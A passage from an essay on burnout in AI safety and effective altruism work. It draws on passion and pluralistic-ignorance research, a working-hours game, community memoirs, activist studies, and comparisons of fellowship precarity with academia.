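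Sometimes people can't leave because they need the money or have children to support. In EA, Torges thinks the obstacle is more often identity. A person may believe that a problem she can see is hers to solve, and that her expected impact justifies what she sacrifices. When colleagues kindly ask what they would do without her, she hears that leaving would be a betrayal. She may also have learned, often long before she joined, to trust arguments over feelings, so she can always explain to herself why her misery doesn't count.

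Torges spent about two years in this state. His job got a little better, then worse, then a little better again, but never bad enough to make leaving the obvious choice. One day he went to the office and intended to start working but could not, as if someone had cut a puppet's strings. Afterwards he could plan only about a week ahead, and taking out the bins and washing the dishes was a big task for one day. He played chess compulsively and watched videos. He thinks his partner, friends and savings probably helped him recover.

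He doesn't expect much from the usual advice to take holidays and set limits, because most people who could follow it wouldn't be burning out. He suggests that people ask themselves whether they could leave, rather than whether they will, and he sees it as a warning sign if leaving feels almost impossible. He also suggests that people who think they are indispensable ask their managers or board for a plan in case they leave.

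Readers pointed out that people who feel trapped often see only two options, staying as they are or quitting. One reader, who runs a coaching charity, found that an hour of administration drained him as much as six hours of anything else, so he hired someone to do it. If changes that small can be enough, some people who believe they have an identity crisis may instead have one task that exhausts them. Another reader burned out in almost exactly the way Torges describes while working for a homelessness charity, before joining EA, so people can get trapped this way without EA's ideas.

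### What psychologists have measured

The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes two ways of loving an activity, a distinction similar to the one Alterman drew for himself. *Passion, Trait Self-Control, and Wellbeing* describes harmonious passion as freely chosen and in keeping with the rest of a person's life. People with obsessive passion feel an urge they can't control, and agree with statements such as "I have the impression that my passion controls me". Vallerand and Robichaud (2024) connect obsessive passion with a need for other people's approval and with self-worth that depends on the activity. Both kinds involve real love of the activity, so a researcher with obsessive passion may be telling the truth when she says she loves her job.

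Curran, Hill and colleagues (2015) combined 94 studies of passion for work, education, sport and leisure. They found these average correlations:

| | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout | −0.53 | 0.13 |
| Rumination (dwelling on the activity) | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Conflict with the rest of life | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| Acting from guilt or to feel worthy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Hours per week | 0.08 | 0.22 |

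The burnout figures come from 15 samples with 5,236 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between obsessive passion and burnout ran from −0.05 to 0.29, so there may be no overall relationship. When the researchers held harmonious passion constant, the correlation was 0.15 and clearly above zero, but it accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in burnout.

People with obsessive passion ruminate more and have more trouble fitting the activity into their lives, which sounds a lot like chronic strain. Yet on average they are barely more burned out than other people, which counts against guilt as the main cause. A lack of harmonious passion is much more closely associated with burnout. This fits Strohl's and Torges's explanations better, since both stress what a person fails to get from her work.

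There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. Burnout includes cynicism about one's work, so people with a harmonious passion for their work will score low on it almost by definition. And 98 percent of the correlations used measurements taken at a single time, so burnout may have reduced harmonious passion, rather than harmonious passion preventing burnout. The results for obsessive passion also varied greatly between studies, so it may matter a great deal in some groups, possibly including AI safety.

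*Passion at Work* (Pollack, Ho and colleagues, 2020) combined 106 samples with 38,481 people and looked only at passion for work. People with more obsessive passion tended to work longer hours (a correlation of 0.27) and to be more emotionally exhausted. They didn't reliably perform better, and they were no more likely to want to quit (a correlation of −0.04). Torges is writing about exhausted people who don't want to leave, although the studies can't show that anything was trapping their participants.

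Volunteers for a cause probably resemble AI safety workers more than employees in general do. *Passion for a cause* (St-Louis, Carbonneau and Vallerand, 2016) reports on volunteers in local emergency and community work and on humanitarian missions abroad. In the first two studies, of 108 and 83 people, those with more obsessive passion reported more injuries from volunteering and were no more satisfied with it. The third study followed 77 volunteers over a three-month mission. Obsessive passion at the start predicted worse health and more physical symptoms at the end, and the researchers traced part of the link to self-neglect. Harmonious passion predicted better health and more satisfaction.

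This study measured passion before the mission, so it is better evidence about cause than a questionnaire given only once. But it included only 77 people, and with a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.30 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.49.

Self-neglect is also central to what the psychologist Vicki Helgeson calls unmitigated communion, a concern for others so strong that it leaves no room for oneself. She contrasts it with communion, which is ordinary warmth and care. In research by Helgeson and her colleagues, much of it based on questionnaires, unmitigated communion is associated with distress, while ordinary communion mostly isn't. Caring a lot about other people doesn't seem to be harmful unless people also ignore their own needs, take over others' problems and depend on others to feel worthwhile. Helgeson developed the idea for close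 relationships and for people coping with illness, so it may not fully apply to a researcher who worries about billions of strangers she will never hear from.

### What should help

A holiday should help Strohl's exhausted game designer if she spends it painting and seeing friends, though the benefit will fade if she returns to the same life. It should do little for someone like Alterman, who would spend it trying to recharge efficiently. How much it helps someone in constant alarm depends largely on whether she brings her phone. Someone who has lost hope will come back to work that seems as futile as before. Someone trapped in the way Torges describes will recover just enough to carry on.

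The explanations differ somewhat more clearly in what they predict about changing jobs. By Strohl's reasoning, a researcher could recover in a job with the same stakes if it gave her some novelty and beauty. If hopelessness is the trouble, she needs a project she believes could work, even a duller one. Torges would expect leaving to help, and would expect some relief as soon as she believed she could leave. If guilt is driving her, she would still feel guilty in the new job.

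The explanations differ most on how success should affect a researcher. Suppose her method for detecting deception in language models works, and a large company adopts it. If she had lost hope, this should help her a great deal. If she feels she owes the world everything, it should help only briefly, because she will soon think about what remains undone. Consistent with this, the Association for Psychological Science's *Certain Kinds of Passion Can Take a Toll on Self-Esteem* reports that self-esteem often fluctuates in people with obsessive passions. If she is trapped, success could make things worse by giving her another reason to stay.

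Hardly anyone has tested these predictions on people in AI safety. The evidence on time off is mostly anecdotal and conflicting. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* mentions many acquaintances who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem, and the animal activist still felt guilty after months abroad. But another member of the community credits recovery to a long process that included months of hiking and travel without phone service. Lalande (2015) describes people with harmonious passion as able to focus on other things when they can't do the activity, so holidays may work best for these people, even though they need them least.

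We can't tell from individual stories which of these things causes exhaustion, because several can happen to the same person. A researcher might give up painting, then start checking the news at night, then lose hope, and by then feel unable to quit. If she moves to another job and recovers, she will probably have changed her hours, manager, colleagues and perhaps city at the same time, and she may not know which change helped.

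## How do status and social pressure reward self-sacrifice?

In the years before his collapse, Tyler Alterman judged effective altruists who had given up less than he had. Anyone who noticed had a reason to work late, even if they didn't share his beliefs about what they owed the world. A group can develop a norm of self-sacrifice this way even if hardly any of its members want it.

### How admiration turns into a rule

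Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that much depends on what people think earns them credit. If they think it goes to whoever works hardest or does the most good, they may try to maximise that. Some keep going past the point where anyone still admires them, because they are guessing what others admire. Rodriguez added that spending time with people who prize self-improvement had left part of her believing she could just not be human. Someone who believes that would feel she ought to be able to match a colleague's 70-hour week.

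The writer Sasha Chapin gives a fuller account, based on friends in the rationalist and EA communities who had sunk into despair. He thinks the trouble begins with a good norm, such as thinking about your effect on the world. The group gives status to people who visibly live by it. Insecure members who depend on the group then cling to the norm until even small departures feel forbidden, and eventually they obey it when they are alone. Chapin had heard of people agonising over whether to buy a $5 snack or give the money to charity, and of people who felt guilty for wanting children. In Bicchieri's terms, he is describing how a social norm becomes a private ideal.

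Chapin thinks that nobody designs these rules and that they are often stricter than anything the group believes. As far as he knows, no rationalist has ever said that people shouldn't write poetry, yet a few told him they felt they shouldn't make weird art. He pointed out that Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger, had written a fantasy novel for fun, but this didn't persuade them. One warning sign, he says, is that people defend their pleasures in the group's language, like a fan of a television dating show who claims to watch it as an experiment in evolutionary psychology. Senior members may not notice any of this, because a newcomer who is rejecting half of her own personality just looks very keen to them.

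Several effective altruists recognised the misery Chapin described but doubted his explanation. One said that status had played little part in their case, and that the danger had come from taking their beliefs very seriously. Another thought most long-standing members would reject the idea that one should never stop thinking about impact, but that enough young people seemed to feel bound by it to make it worth discussing. This reply fits Chapin's account quite well, since he never claimed that most members endorse the idea.

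### Sixty hours a week

People can also end up working longer than they want even when they understand the situation perfectly. Suppose Hanna, the researcher who cancelled her trip to Portugal, has a colleague named Tom, and each works either 45 or 60 hours a week. Whoever works longer gains 3 points of standing, and the other loses 3. Anyone who works 60 hours loses 2 points of health.

| | Tom works 45 hours | Tom works 60 hours |
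|---|---|---|
| Hanna works 45 hours | Hanna 0, Tom 0 | Hanna −3, Tom 1 |
| Hanna works 60 hours | Hanna 1, Tom −3 | Hanna −2, Tom −2 |

If Tom works 45 hours, Hanna gets 3 − 2 = 1 by working 60 and 0 by working 45. If Tom works 60, she gets −2 by working 60 and −3 by working 45. So 60 hours is better for her whatever Tom does, and the same reasoning applies to him. They both work 60 hours and get −2, although they would both get 0 if they both worked 45. Neither gains standing, because neither works longer than the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

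Hanna can't fix it alone, since cutting her hours would take her from −2 to −3. A promise to each other would be unreliable, because either of them could gain a point by breaking it.

Now suppose that working longer gains only 1 point of standing and costs the other person 1. If Tom works 45 hours, Hanna gets 1 − 2 = −1 by working 60, which is worse than the 0 she gets by working 45. If he works 60, she gets −2 by matching him and −1 by working 45. The shorter week is now better in both cases. In general, if *s* is the standing at stake and *h* is the health cost, working 60 hours instead of 45 changes Hanna's total by *s* − *h* whatever Tom does. The contest therefore ends once Hanna and Tom care less about status than about their health, even if status still matters to them.

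The game leaves out the value of the work itself. If both people care about the cause, and each person's extra 15 hours are worth *v* points to both of them, each gets 2*v* − 2 when both work long weeks. That is better than both working short weeks whenever *v* is more than 1. Whether people see the norm as useful or as a trap therefore depends on whether they think extra hours do a lot of good or that tired researchers mostly produce worse research.

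Some evidence suggests that people in ordinary jobs compete over hours. Quartz's *The silly reason men work (or pretend to work) extremely long hours* describes a working paper that used more than a decade of data on working men in the Netherlands. Men who worked less than their colleagues and friends reported being unhappy, and they changed their hours to match or exceed those of their peers. The researchers attributed this to perceived status and called it "conspicuous work". Colleagues may also get busy at the same time for other reasons, such as a shared deadline, so status might not explain all of the matching.

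### Misreading the group

Hanna has to guess how much standing a long week will earn her, and people are often wrong about what their own group thinks. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes it as members of a group systematically misjudging one another's attitudes, feelings and private behaviour. They are confident in these mistaken judgments. In a study published in 1931, Daniel Katz found that most white members of college fraternities had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they thought most other members did object, and they consistently voted for exclusion.

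Miller also describes students who don't understand a lecture but don't ask questions. Each stays quiet for fear of looking stupid, but assumes the others are quiet because they understand. Colleagues who all work through August, though each would rather be away, may similarly assume that the others want to work.

In larger groups, members have to judge the group by the people they notice, and Miller reports that the most visible members tend to be those who most strongly embody what sets it apart. Prison guards and prisoners, for example, both overestimated their own side's hostility to the other, partly because hardliners acted as spokesmen. In AI safety, people are more likely to tell stories about a man who dropped out of university, moved across the country and works every weekend than about a woman who leaves work at half past five.

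People could plausibly make this kind of mistake about rest. Munsch and colleagues' *Pluralistic Ignorance and the Flexibility Bias* (2014) reports an experiment in which participants viewed workers who asked for flexible hours or permission to work elsewhere more favourably than they expected others to. Mistaken beliefs about a group can also change what people privately want. The Behavioral Scientist's *Pluralistic Ignorance* summarises a 1993 study by Prentice and Miller in which students thought they were less comfortable with campus drinking than their peers were. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they imagined, while the women's did not. The men's change resembles Chapin's last stage, in which members come to obey the rule even when alone.

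Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, set out the mechanism in a mathematical model. Each person can publicly back a new norm (*x* = 1), back the old one (*x* = −1) or keep quiet (*x* = 0), and chooses whichever gives the highest value of

*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*.

Here *b* is the practical benefit of the new norm and *c* is what a person loses by taking any public position. Her own attitude is *y*, which runs from −1 to 1, and *ỹ* is her guess at the group's average attitude. The weight *k*₁ measures how much she cares about being true to herself, and *k*₂ measures how much she cares about what others think.

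Suppose the new norm is taking all of one's holiday, with invented values of *b* = 0.1, *c* = 0.1, *k*₁ = 0.5 and *k*₂ = 1. Hanna mildly favours holidays (*y* = 0.4) but thinks her colleagues disapprove of them (*ỹ* = −0.6). Speaking up for holidays gives her 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and keeping quiet gives her 0. She instead praises people who work through their holidays, which gives her −0.1 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.2, and her colleagues become a little surer that everyone disapproves of holidays. If she learned that they felt as she does (*ỹ* = 0.4), speaking up for holidays would give her 0.6, so she would do it.

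In a model by Gavrilets and his co-authors, people can misjudge what others believe even when nobody hides anything, because they may change their own minds faster than they revise their beliefs about others. This misjudgment, called pluralistic ignorance, develops slowly and lasts in "tight" cultures, where norms are strict and dissent is punished, but peaks sharply and then fades in "loose" ones. The AI safety community seems loose about odd opinions but perhaps tighter about commitment to the cause. The researchers built the model for whole societies, so it is only a rough guide to a community of a few thousand.

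The model and the working-hours game imply different remedies. If Hanna's colleagues don't really admire long weeks, she and Tom may be competing for status that nobody would give them, and learning this could be enough to get them to go home earlier. But honest conversation won't change much if the colleagues do admire long weeks, or if a manager uses hours to decide who gets the next contract.

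The most direct evidence on how well alignment researchers know one another's views comes from a survey of about 125 of them, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Respondents gave their own opinions and guessed the community's. They overestimated how much the community valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much it valued a strong work ethic, collaboration and people skills. So respondents did misjudge the community's views, but this finding doesn't support the idea that members overestimate each other's regard for hard work.

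It doesn't refute the idea either. The question was about the single quality that makes a person most effective, so people who guessed too high for intelligence had to guess too low for something else. A researcher can also value a strong work ethic and still want her colleagues to take time off. It would be better to ask people how much rest a committed colleague should take, and then how much they think the other respondents would approve of.

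Berg and colleagues found that respondents also misread the community in another way, which may matter more for rest. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, within five years, but they thought the community did. A researcher who believed everyone around her was working to a five-year deadline would have felt a pressure that most of them didn't feel. The survey dates from spring 2024, and AI has advanced so much since then that people probably now expect artificial general intelligence sooner.

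### Ranking people by talent

Exaggerated ideas about how much colleagues value intelligence may also do harm. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022), a LessWrong post by someone about to drop out of Stanford to work on alignment, blames a good deal of burnout on the constant ranking of people by talent. It caricatures the community as telling each newcomer that she is an X percent researcher and should stay only if X exceeds some threshold. The writer thinks that nobody can judge this well after one year, and that it is miserable to belong to a community that keeps hinting you are not good enough and never can be. The writer didn't know whether burnout was unusually common among rationalists, and didn't claim that ranking was the only cause.

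One commenter studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months before attending a rationality workshop in 2015. A senior member of the community told them directly that they were probably not smart enough to work on alignment. Two years later, the senior member admitted having been wrong.

Another commenter explained that ranking can lead to self-sacrifice when it combines two thoughts, "the world will still burn" and "you are not good enough". If extinction is likely, a day off with the family feels like a betrayal, because nothing else will matter if the world ends. But she also knows that she will never be Eliezer Yudkowsky or Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. She could do her share and go home if she had only the first thought, or look for work that suited her better if she had only the second. Someone who believes both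 may conclude that the only way to make up for her lack of talent is to give up everything else.

This is one commenter's impression of what other people think and feel. Imposter syndrome and guilt were each common in Greenberg's survey, but he didn't say how many people had both.

The main objection was that every high-stakes field filters people. The commenter who raised it said that medical schools reject applicants with poor grades in organic chemistry, armies take decades to choose their generals, and academia is brutal. They added that people should partly filter themselves because bad alignment work can do real damage. Someone else argued that looking for outliers makes sense if exceptional people produce most of the value and nobody knows how to train them. The workshop attendee replied that filtering matters, but that no other community they had belonged to told people so bluntly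 that they might not be smart enough. They suspected that too many people heard this and gave up too early.

Unlike a doctor, who qualifies once, a fellow who applies to a new programme every few months is judged again each time. These judgements also come early, given how long research takes. One participant in the discussion had heard from researchers that six months of work is hard to evaluate and that one to two years is more realistic.

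Softer messages can also do harm. A former researcher replied that they had fallen below the threshold, wished they had given up sooner, and were glad to have a relaxed, well-paid job in machine learning. The researcher wanted the community to keep stating the threshold, because encouraging too many people to try would make more people suffer in the same way. Their experience supports telling people their odds plainly once, before they change their lives, but not reminding them of their rank every week afterwards.

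### Living among colleagues

Losing standing hurts more when a person's work, home and friends all come from the same group. A participant in the Generator Residency spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a Bay Area workplace that hosts people from many AI safety organisations. The participant later wrote that people in the Bay Area who already share a home and an office with others in the field can easily spend their lunches, evenings and weekends with them too.

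One resident came to the programme well connected and fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in AI safety. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career, and dropped some of their existing AI safety work. Workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and the surroundings made that harder.

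Immersion also changes what seems normal. The participant noticed that the summer had altered which career choices seemed reasonable. A colleague was bothered to find that he had picked up so many gestures and speech patterns that somebody could tell whom he had been copying. People could easily pick up one another's working hours in the same way, without noticing.

Reputation among friends can also affect a person's career directly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than a stranger he has to check. If other people hire the same way, Hanna's housemates may one day decide whether to recommend her for a job, so she has reason to care whether they think she is serious. That concern makes *s* larger in the working-hours game.

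Living together might correct some misreadings, though. Tom's colleagues see him only at his desk, but his housemates see him asleep on the sofa at eight in the evening and know that he needs rest. Whether immersion strengthens the norm probably depends on whether people feel able to be idle in front of each other.

The participant was mostly glad about the summer and said that being among people who understand an unusual career makes it less lonely. Constellation is intense, though, and the participant acknowledged that other high-pressure fields may produce the same patterns. Academics also tend to date each other, according to Transformer.

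### Extreme cases

In a few groups around the rationalist community, isolation and a sense of enormous personal importance went much further. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor (2021) describes her time as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2015 to 2017. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clearer thinking, shared much of MIRI's social circle. Around 2017, as leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, MIRI grew secretive, and people tried to convince Taylor that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI. She came to feel that nobody else could solve alignment and that it was uniquely her job. Most of her social life was inside the community, and she became distant from old friends and family.

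In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break that involved psychedelic drugs. She believed she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate circle who had gone into psychiatric institutions.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed Taylor's explanation. He argued that most and perhaps all of these people had been involved with a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, or with a splinter group, and that a mixture of drugs and paranoia had made them ill. After speaking to Vassar, Alexander added a note saying they agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses in one part of the rationalist network, but that Vassar denied his ideas had caused it. Taylor replied that Alexander was being inconsistent. She argued that the charge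 against Vassar depends on people being able to affect each other's minds that much by talking, and that if they can, Alexander should not be so quick to dismiss stranger theories of psychological influence.

The exchange leaves the cause open, and several possible causes affected the same few people. Taylor does not say that long hours made her ill. She had no trouble with an overfull calendar at MIRI, and she doesn't regret going there instead of to Google or academia. Her memoir is better evidence about isolation and exaggerated responsibility than about competition to work hardest.

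For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups around the community. These groups included Leverage Research, an organisation that drifted into the occult, and the Zizians, whom Brennan describes as linked to six violent deaths. Members of both felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived, and small details of daily life seemed to affect the fate of humanity. Even guilt and martyrdom could be appealing, because they proved that a person would sacrifice everything for her beliefs. Leverage gave many of its researchers work, housing, friends, romance and therapy, and some found themselves helpless after they left.

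Brennan contrasts the groups where people came to harm with Benton House, an early rationalist group house. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, and got himself out of bed by thinking that the whole future depended on his learning to program. He learned, became less depressed, and now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. He had much the same belief about the stakes as the people who came to harm, but his housemates helped him act on it by taking driving lessons and getting a job. Blume said that nobody could live on that sort of motivation forever. Brennan noticed that groups with practical goals tended to stay healthy, while those that spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's psychology tended not to.

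Brennan is a rationalist who knew many of the interviewees personally. Brennan chose most of the groups because they had gone wrong, so the essay can help show how a group goes bad but not how often that happens. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just more interesting to read about, and Brennan considers the community as a whole "remarkably functional".

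### Activists in other movements

Activists in other movements also face pressure to sacrifice themselves. For *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*, Chen and Gorski (2015) interviewed 22 activists from a wide range of movements in the United States. They used grounded theory, building their explanation from the interviews instead of testing an existing one. The activists described movement cultures that hastened burnout and made activism less effective, including what one activist called a "culture of martyrdom".

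George Mason University's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (2016) reports that 17 of the activists in this study (77 percent) attributed illnesses to burnout. One had caught pneumonia twice. Some had been too depressed to get out of bed and start work. Two blamed stress for their cancer, though nobody can tell from an interview what caused a particular cancer. Gorski said that activists often see self-care as a breach of their commitment to "selflessness".

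Chen and Gorski interviewed 14 people who campaigned on education. The Society Pages reports that these activists felt guilty for taking time for themselves and even for talking about burnout. Activists of colour met racism inside the movement, which hastened their burnout, so a campaign that stopped encouraging martyrdom could still wear some of its members out. Faunalytics' *No One's Paying Me To Cry* describes animal rights activists who treated burnout as a source of pride. Their groups discouraged sick leave on the grounds that the animals were going through worse. An AI safety researcher who compares her tiredness with human extinction will likewise always conclude that her tiredness matters less.

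Chen and Gorski interviewed two small samples of activists about their own burnout, so the interviews can't show whether people who stayed well had worked in the same culture. Gorski has since interviewed more than a hundred others, and he gives personal motives at least as much weight as status. He told VICE, for *When Dismantling Power Dismantles You Instead*, that burnout seems to have the same source as activism itself, and that it arises when people feel a sense of urgency but change is slow.

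The activists' experience suggests that a community can develop a norm of self-sacrifice without expected-value calculations or forecasts about AI. But their accounts are about proving devotion, and someone who works in AI safety may feel she also has to prove her ability, which is the subject of the 2022 post.

Nah's *Navigating mental and emotional wellbeing in risky forms of human rights activism* found that human rights activists, too, felt self-indulgent when they looked after themselves, although they also said the work brought them wellbeing. Some leaders worried that revealing their fears and vulnerabilities would make the movement lose momentum. Each leader's worry may be reasonable, but when they all hide their exhaustion, volunteers try to keep up with people who never seem to tire.

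## How much of the problem is ordinary working conditions?

Junior lawyers and hospital doctors also work late and hide their tiredness, though few of them think humanity's survival depends on their work. One reader told Julian Hazell that talk of a special moral burden was flattering, and suspected that much of the distress in AI safety comes from the same kind of pressure that these lawyers and doctors face.

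A flattering explanation for exhaustion can be true, but its appeal is a reason to be wary of people's own accounts, which make up almost all of the forum posts. A researcher may sincerely believe that she lies awake because of AI when the cause is a manager who never answers her messages.

### The comparison with academia

The reader tested the idea by comparing Greenberg's survey with studies of doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), found with help from a GPT model. The table below gives the main comparisons, with sample sizes and wording corrected to match the original studies.

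| Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics | Academic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off: 68% | Work-life balance among top five concerns: 78% | About 6,300 doctoral students, 2019 |
| Imposter syndrome: 60% | Frequent imposter thoughts: 42% | 302 doctoral students in Australia |
| Anxiety or worry: 54% | Clinically significant anxiety symptoms: 17% | 15,626 doctoral students in nine studies |
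| Hopelessness or depression: 29% | Clinically significant depressive symptoms: 24% | 23,469 doctoral students in 16 studies |
| Loneliness or isolation: 32% | Severe loneliness: almost 25% | 222 doctoral researchers, German lockdown |
| Considered cutting back or leaving: 45% | Considered leaving research over work-related mental health: 51% | Over 7,600 postdocs, 2020 |

Hardly any row of the table measures the same thing in both groups, although the groups look alike at first glance. The 78 percent comes from a survey by the journal Nature in which, according to Inside Higher Ed, students ranked their concerns. Even a contented student has five top concerns, so the figure doesn't mean that 78 percent were struggling. In the same survey, 37 percent said they had a good work-life balance. Poor balance also doesn't always mean being unable to stop thinking about work. A student who stays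 in the laboratory until nine because her supervisor expects it may forget about work once she leaves.

The evidence on imposter syndrome is mixed even within academia. The 42 percent figure comes from the Australian study, while students in Nature's survey ranked imposter syndrome among their smallest worries.

The measures being compared differ most in the rows on anxiety and depression. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that mostly used symptom questionnaires with a cutoff. Greenberg's respondents only had to pick "anxiety or worry" from a list, and many doctoral students who would also pick it would score below the cutoff. So the gap between 54 percent of Greenberg's respondents and 17 percent of doctoral students doesn't show that people in AI safety are three times as anxious.

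The depression figure is also uncertain. The pooled studies found rates from 10 to 47 percent, and Satinsky and colleagues note that the kind of questionnaire these studies used finds about twice as many cases as clinical interviews do. *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* reports that 57 percent of participants scored above the cutoff for moderate-to-severe depression. Depending on the study chosen, doctoral students could appear slightly better off than Greenberg's respondents or much worse off.

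The reader's table also listed figures of 39.3 percent for anxiety symptoms and 26.5 percent for depressive symptoms, both attributed to Nature's survey of postdocs. Neither figure appears in Nature's editorial on that survey, which reports that 23 percent of respondents had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work, and that another 26 percent wanted help but hadn't sought it yet.

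Nature also ran that survey in June and July 2020, when the pandemic had frozen hiring at many universities, and describes the respondents as self-selecting. The loneliness figure has a similar problem. *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022) asked people about life during a lockdown, when many people with good jobs were also lonely.

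The figures on leaving are the closest match, though Greenberg's includes people who only thought about cutting back, and Nature's covers only people who thought about leaving because of their mental health. PNN's *Nearly half of PhD students have an increased risk*, on a survey of Dutch doctoral candidates, shows how much that restriction matters. 41.6 percent had considered quitting, but the share for whom mental health played a role was 12.8 percent. A third of the candidates had serious symptoms of burnout, while 59 percent of Greenberg's respondents had some experience of it.

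The comparison can't show which group is worse off, but it does show that many people can be anxious, overworked and close to quitting without believing that their work might prevent human extinction. A high rate of distress in AI safety is therefore not enough to show that the mission is responsible.

### Whether academia is a fair benchmark

One reader contrasted AI safety with academia, which has low pay, a surplus of people with doctorates and a lack of job security, and thought that similar distress in AI safety must have some further source. Constant exposure to the idea of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

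This is a good argument if its premise is true. When two groups are equally distressed, the cause of AI safety could explain some of the distress only if their working conditions differ. The dispute therefore depends on how secure and well run AI safety jobs are. The first reader's case became much stronger when someone looked for employment figures.

### Short contracts and repeated applications

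Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people in AI safety have permanent jobs and how many are on fellowships, on grants or looking for work. The best available numbers are estimates of about 1,100 full-time workers and 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places a year. The fellowship figure is a projection by people who run training programmes. They also expected about 300 places outside research.

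A rough conversion makes the two comparable. If the average fellowship is full-time and lasts three months, 2,250 places a year amount to

2,250 × 3/12 ≈ 560 fellows

at any one moment, or about one for every two employees. However, 80,000 Hours thinks the count of 1,100 may miss a few thousand people. With a workforce of 4,000, there would be one fellow for every seven employees. Part-time fellowships would lower the ratio further, and people living on independent grants would add to the number without secure work.

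Getting a fellowship is also hard. MATS accepted about 15 percent of applicants around 2024 and more recently between 4 and 7 percent. If programmes' decisions were independent, someone with a 5 percent chance at each of five programmes would have about a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of being rejected by all five. In practice the decisions are correlated because programmes look for similar things, so strong applicants get several offers while others get none for a long time. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, has said that many of the people it rejects are proficient researchers without better options.

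Many people accepted into MATS soon have to apply for more funding. Kidd reported in a forum comment that 63 percent of past MATS scholars applied for independent research funding immediately after the programme, to continue their research for at least four months. By MATS's more recent figures, about three quarters of fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months. In 2024, fellows had to win an outside grant to enter it.

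MATS followed one cohort beyond the extension. Five months later, the 18 people in it were doing the following:

- 6 were doing independent research;
- 4 were in doctoral programmes;
- 3 worked at established organisations;
- 3 were unemployed;
- the other 2 fell outside these groups.

MATS attributed the unemployment partly to there being fewer positions than researchers who wanted them. With only 18 people, three unemployed is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 39 percent, and the result describes only one cohort. However, MATS's interviews with employers and funders in late 2025 also suggest that jobs were hard to get. Organisations wanted senior people who could work with almost no supervision, and large AI companies filled many posts internally.

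An analysis of 647 alumni of nine relatively advanced fellowships found that 21.5 percent had done another fellowship of this kind at some point, and only 11.1 percent did one afterwards, so the idea that people drift endlessly from one fellowship to the next is exaggerated. But the analysis doesn't count failed applications or alumni who moved to a short grant instead, and those are a large part of what makes living on fellowships and short grants tiring.

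I think this mostly defeats the objection that AI safety lacks academia's structural problems, at least for people early in their careers. Some fellowships pay well, so the comparison with academic pay is weak. But fellows may have less job security than postdocs, because a postdoc usually worries about the next contract every year or two and a fellow every few months. The objection is still reasonable for permanent staff. If they are as strained as the fellows, short contracts can't explain their strain.

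### Managers who are good in a crisis

The Generator resident who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation also noticed that several residents were surprised by how badly basic collaboration with more senior people went. Expectations were unclear, communication was poor, and tasks that weren't urgent got forgotten. Some of these senior people were remarkably effective in emergencies but much less reliable the rest of the time.

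The resident suggests that the field's sense of emergency contributes to poor management. People who believe they are in an emergency reward those who rise to it, and may come to see clear instructions and regular feedback as too trivial for the situation. A junior researcher then spends a week guessing what her manager wants, which is unpleasant for her and wastes time on a project that was supposed to be urgent.

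These are one person's observations of one intense programme, but evidence from academia makes them easier to believe. Inside Higher Ed reports that in Nature's 2019 survey, students' satisfaction was strongly related to how they got on with their supervisors. Half the students had less than an hour alone with their supervisor each week, and nearly a quarter would have changed supervisors if they could.

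A senior programme manager gave the resident a different explanation. In this manager's experience, people in AI safety burn out even when they don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to disengage. If that is right, overwork can't be the whole explanation. It counts less against bad management as an explanation, since people can work ordinary hours and still have no idea whether they are doing a good job.

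### One fellow's four months

*The job demands-resources model of burnout* (Demerouti, Bakker and colleagues, 2001) divides the conditions of ordinary jobs into demands and resources. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort and so cause strain, such as deadlines, upset clients or shift work. Resources help a person reach her goals, reduce the demands or let her learn, and they include feedback, support and a say in decisions. Heavy demands lead mainly to exhaustion, and a lack of resources leads mainly to disengagement, because people who can't make progress stop trying. This pattern appeared among 374 German employees in human services, industry and transport. Later versions of the model add that resources can soften the effect of demands.

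Suppose a fellow named Ines has a four-month grant to study how language models conceal information. She moves to Berkeley, where her mentor cancels every other meeting, and spends the first three weeks working out what the mentor wants. Two applications for her next position are due in week nine, before she has any results to include.

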